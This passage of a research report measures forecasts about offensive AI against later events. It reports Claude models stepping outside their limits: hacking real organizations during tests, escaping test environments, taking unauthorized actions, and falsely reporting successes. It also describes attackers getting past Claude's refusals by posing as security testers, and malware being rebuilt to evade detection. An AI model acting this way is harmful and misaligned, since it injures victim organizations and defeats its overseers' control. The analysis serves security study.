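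The first example shows a weakness in the score, which measures whether an attacker could use AI but not whether AI would help, as the survey's profit rating was meant to do. The flaw scores 0 even though Mehra and colleagues acknowledge that simple software could write the malicious request without AI. Because language models can write so many kinds of text and code, a great many flaws may score 0. The researchers expect frequent ties and suggest combining their score with CVSS, the standard measure of a flaw's severity. Yes-or-no questions leave less room for opinion than a seven-point scale, although the analyst still has to decide which steps to skip and what counts as a ready-to-use tool.

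Mehra and colleagues borrow concepts from the survey but don't use its mathematics. They adopt its division between attacks that use AI and attacks on AI models, and concentrate on the former. They also draw on its list of five tasks that AI can do for an attacker: prediction, generation, analysis, retrieval and decision-making. Of the four ratings in the survey's threat score, only achievability has a close counterpart in their method. They describe the survey as the only earlier attempt they know of to quantify the threat of offensive AI, and credit it with 24 threats. That number comes from the preprint, although they cite the journal article.

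Mehra and colleagues have not yet tested their scores against real attacks. They propose checking whether attackers use AI to exploit flaws more often when more tools, datasets and data-generating software are available.

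## The forecasts and what happened afterwards

Mirsky and colleagues made five forecasts about how attacks would change. They described the timing only in phrases such as "the near future" and "over the next few years", and gave no probabilities. The table sets out their reasons and a fair test for each forecast.

| Forecast | Reason given | A hit would be | A miss would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled incidents increase only at the start and end of attacks | Attackers know little about a victim's network, so they must build and test their models elsewhere | AI use stays concentrated in preparation and final damage | Attackers also use AI to move around inside networks |
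| Bots that work through varied networks on their own are unlikely soon | AI cannot effectively learn new tasks by itself | People still direct each move of an intrusion | AI finds its way through unfamiliar networks with little direction |
| Deepfake phishing increases | The technology is mature, hard to counter, good at exploiting trust, fast and unexpected | Cases and losses grow | Cases stay rare |
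| Attackers trade stealth for many parallel attempts | AI makes attempts cheap, and one success is enough | Fast, conspicuous campaigns replace slow, covert ones | Covert campaigns remain just as common |
| Defenders have to automate | Attackers will use AI-enabled bots | Defenders let software detect and respond to attacks | People can still keep up |

The forecasts appeared in 2021 and again in the journal version, so it is reasonable to read "the next few years" as including 2025 and 2026. A stricter reader could choose an earlier cutoff, which would make the two forecasts about the limits of AI look more accurate.

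### Deepfake fraud

The forecast about deepfakes has been the most accurate. In early 2024, Hong Kong police described a fraud in which an employee transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. Arup, a British engineering firm, later confirmed that it was the victim. The loss was about a hundred times that of the 2019 voice fraud.

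The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report for 2025. The news site PPC Land reports 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI and more than $893 million in losses, about 4% of all losses reported to the center. The methods included cloned voices, fake videos and forged identity documents, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

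Most of this money was lost to fraud outside the survey's focus. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI total to investment scams and just over $30 million to business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to divert a company's payment. IC3 puts all losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, so the known AI share is about 1%. The true share may be higher, because an accountant who falls for a good voice clone may never find out that AI was involved. The FBI also says its AI figures could be too low.

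The FBI's figures have no earlier year for comparison, so they cannot show growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February 2026, concludes that AI has very likely contributed to the recent increase in phishing and deepfakes, because the work is well within AI's abilities and several sources report that attackers use it. The forecast came true, although nobody has measured how much of the increase is due to AI.

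### AI inside the victim's network

The forecast that AI would matter mainly at the start and end of attacks also looked sound until mid-2025. That July, Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito reviewed the misuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing*. They found attackers using language models to gather information, develop malware and write phishing messages. The models sped up familiar work but did not produce new methods of attack.

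Two months later, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a campaign that went much further. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Inside the victims' networks, Claude looked for valuable systems, collected and tested credentials, moved to other machines and sorted stolen data. The operators got around Claude's training to refuse harmful requests by posing as security professionals testing a client's defenses.

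Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved a few important steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials or extracting data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. But Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

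This campaign contradicts the forecast that AI use would grow only at the two ends of an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes spies, criminals and a political activist working in a similar way. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. In one case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for extortion, used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate customers of one software provider, in about 34 hours. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and can see only the use of its own models, so its report does not show how common such attacks are.

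The evidence that AI use has grown at the end of attacks is weaker. Mirsky and colleagues gave record tampering as their example, but the 2025 campaign ended in theft, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not list tampering in its table of major threats.

The forecast about autonomous bots is harder to judge. Mirsky and colleagues wrote about botnets, which are networks of infected machines. Claude sent commands to the infected machines from outside rather than running on them. But it completed several attack steps without human help, and the survey's definition of an AI-driven bot requires only one.

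In February 2026, the safety report applied a stricter test and found no reported case of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish by itself. Such systems still issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. By this standard, the forecast still held more than four years after the preprint.

### Research demonstrations and test accidents

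AI models were quickly getting better at simulated attacks. In one simulation described in *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model 18 months earlier, although no publicly available model finished. That spring, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that models had completed its 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network for the first time. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a model from another developer in 2 of 10.

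The closest events to the bot attacks that the survey described as unlikely were accidents during testing. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In each run, a single copy of a model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human direction. One model published malicious software in a public repository, then used credentials from a system that had installed it to enter a security company's database. Another attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

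No criminals took part in these incidents, and the models ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released products. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their activity or coordinate with other copies. The incidents therefore can't be used to estimate how often criminals succeed this way, but they show that a model can work through unfamiliar systems unaided. One incident happened in January 2026, before the safety report appeared, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

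Other tests produced similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK institute in which a Claude model, deliberately given internet access, took unauthorized actions.

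### Models that attackers did not have to train

In the survey, Mirsky and colleagues based their two forecasts about the limits of AI on the expectation that attackers would have to train their own models without knowing the victim's network, and that a large model would be easy to notice inside it. They expected large models to stand out less, though, as companies ran more of their own.

General-purpose language models removed much of the first obstacle. Their training already covers a broad range of the technology that many companies share. Happe and Cito cite industry studies in which over 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 companies managed their users' logins mainly with Microsoft's Active Directory. Human penetration testers can reuse what they learned on one network when they attack the next, and a model can apply the same kind of knowledge. It can use the result of one command to choose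 the next, so it does not need to train on Halden's network beforehand.

The second obstacle mattered less once the model could run outside the victim's network. At Halden, the intruders' server could send each result to a model in a provider's data center, receive a command in return and pass it to the infected laptop. Halden's network would carry only commands and results, as it would with a human intruder. Mirsky and colleagues had mentioned sending observations elsewhere for processing, but gave this option little weight in their forecasts. The intruders' speed might still expose them, since the 2025 campaign carried out several operations per second at its peak.

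Part of the survey's reasoning has held up. Models are still too large to build into malware, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some experimental malware instead contacts an outside AI service while it runs, but the provider can disrupt the malware by suspending the attacker's account.

Attackers who rely on a provider therefore risk being detected by that provider. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign from activity on its own service and banned the accounts. But attackers can avoid this oversight by running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers. They can also use someone else's account. In one case from Anthropic's 2026 report, an attacker used a victim's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

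Happe and Cito treat the survey as a description of the field before language models. They quote its view that AI was not mature enough for unsupervised attacks, then argue that language models have since sped up adoption and fulfilled some of its predictions, including those about social engineering, exploit development and information gathering. They consider the four automation capabilities and campaign planning covered by research, and password guessing and virtualization detection covered implicitly.

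They also describe prototypes that can gain higher privileges and spread through a network, although industry was not yet using them. In 2023, researchers were testing such systems on a single vulnerable Linux machine. By February 2025, one prototype was attacking an Active Directory network, but its results varied between runs. PentestGPT, one of the early systems, worked with a human operator. Deng Gelei, an author of the survey, led the team that published PentestGPT in August 2023, less than a year after the survey's journal version went online.

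### How much of the work is the model's?

Riegler and colleagues argue that common tests of offensive AI overstate harm and attribute to the model work done by the software around it. In their first experiment, five small models generated 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two larger ones. An AI judge rated 40% of the attempts against Claude Sonnet 4 as successful. One of the researchers then read the answers rated successful and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often misclassified neatly structured refusals as compliance. The error was much smaller for OpenAI's GPT-4o, where the rate fell from 60.9% to 45.8%.

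In the second experiment, the researchers planted nine flaws in a small program. They combined a small model with conventional tools, including pattern searches, hand-made test inputs and software that detects crashes. The complete system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model triggered none of the flaws and identified the right line of code for only two. The researchers conclude only that a score for the whole system is misleading as a score for the model. They do not claim that the surrounding software matters more than the model, because they had refined the system against these same flaws and did not test a larger model.

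Their first criticism applies less to the record of real attacks, because whether a theft happened does not depend on an AI judge's opinion. For the 2025 campaign, Anthropic counted confirmed intrusions, not the successes that Claude reported to its operators. Claude's false reports of success were a version of the same measurement problem, and anyone who relied on them would have overestimated what the campaign achieved.

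The second criticism fits that campaign well. The group's own software divided the attack into tasks, tracked its progress and combined the results, while ordinary open-source tools did much of the technical work. The estimate of 80 to 90% therefore describes the whole system, not Claude alone. This distinction would matter little to Halden during an attack, because the company would face the whole system. It matters more for predicting who could carry one out, since a group may have the model but lack the skill to build the rest.

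That barrier may not last. According to Anthropic's 2026 report, publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of the software used in the 2025 campaign. Riegler and colleagues accept that such software becomes a commodity once someone publishes it, and that the difficulty of building it does little to stop states and organized criminals. The test accidents, in which single copies of advanced models worked alone, suggest that the strongest models may need less support than the small one in the experiment.

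### Many attempts at once

The forecast that attackers would make many parallel attempts has a simple economic basis. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each success costs *c*/*p* on average. A full attempt at the simulated attack in *Sovereign by necessity* cost about £65. An attacker who succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would then spend £65,000 per success, which could still be profitable if the data or ransom were worth more.

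In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make this argument about criminals who want money and do not care whose it is. They think even frequent failures and invented results would matter little at a large enough scale. The 2025 campaign suggests a limit, because its operators had to check Claude's findings. The argument also does not apply to a spy who needs documents from one ministry.

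The recent cases support only part of Mirsky and colleagues' forecast that attackers would give up stealth for scale. In one case, ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they used one software provider to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. But a Russian espionage group in the same Anthropic report used AI to stay hidden. Its software checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt the malware until they could not. The group also targeted more than 20 organizations, so AI can provide both stealth and scale.

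They had also expected attackers to overwhelm response teams with thousands of attempts. The clearest example so far involves false reports of software flaws, not intrusions. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how anyone with a language model can produce a plausible but wrong report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Enough of these reports can keep software maintainers from dealing with real flaws.

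### Automated defense

The Russian group's methods show why defenders may have to automate. Many security products recognize malware by features that analysts have already identified. If attackers can rebuild their malware faster than analysts can identify the new version, this kind of detection will always be late.

Defenders have also made progress with AI. In the final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defense research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in real software, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI companies have announced agents that find and fix flaws, and Anthropic used Claude to analyze the data from its 2025 investigation. These examples show that automated defense is possible, but they don't show how many ordinary companies depend on it.

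Defenders also face obstacles that attackers do not. The safety report notes that AI security tools have no standard quality tests, which makes the tools hard to adopt where reliability is essential. An attacker can tolerate a tool that often fails. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* adds that AI defenders are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. It still says that defensive AI could restore the balance in the long run.

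Mirsky and colleagues wanted people to stay in control of high-level strategy even when bots handled the defense. At Halden, software could disconnect an infected laptop immediately, while a person decided whether to shut down the engineering server and stop work. Some of the thefts in Anthropic's 2026 report were completed within hours of first access, so a security team that waited until the next morning to read its alerts might find the designs already stolen.
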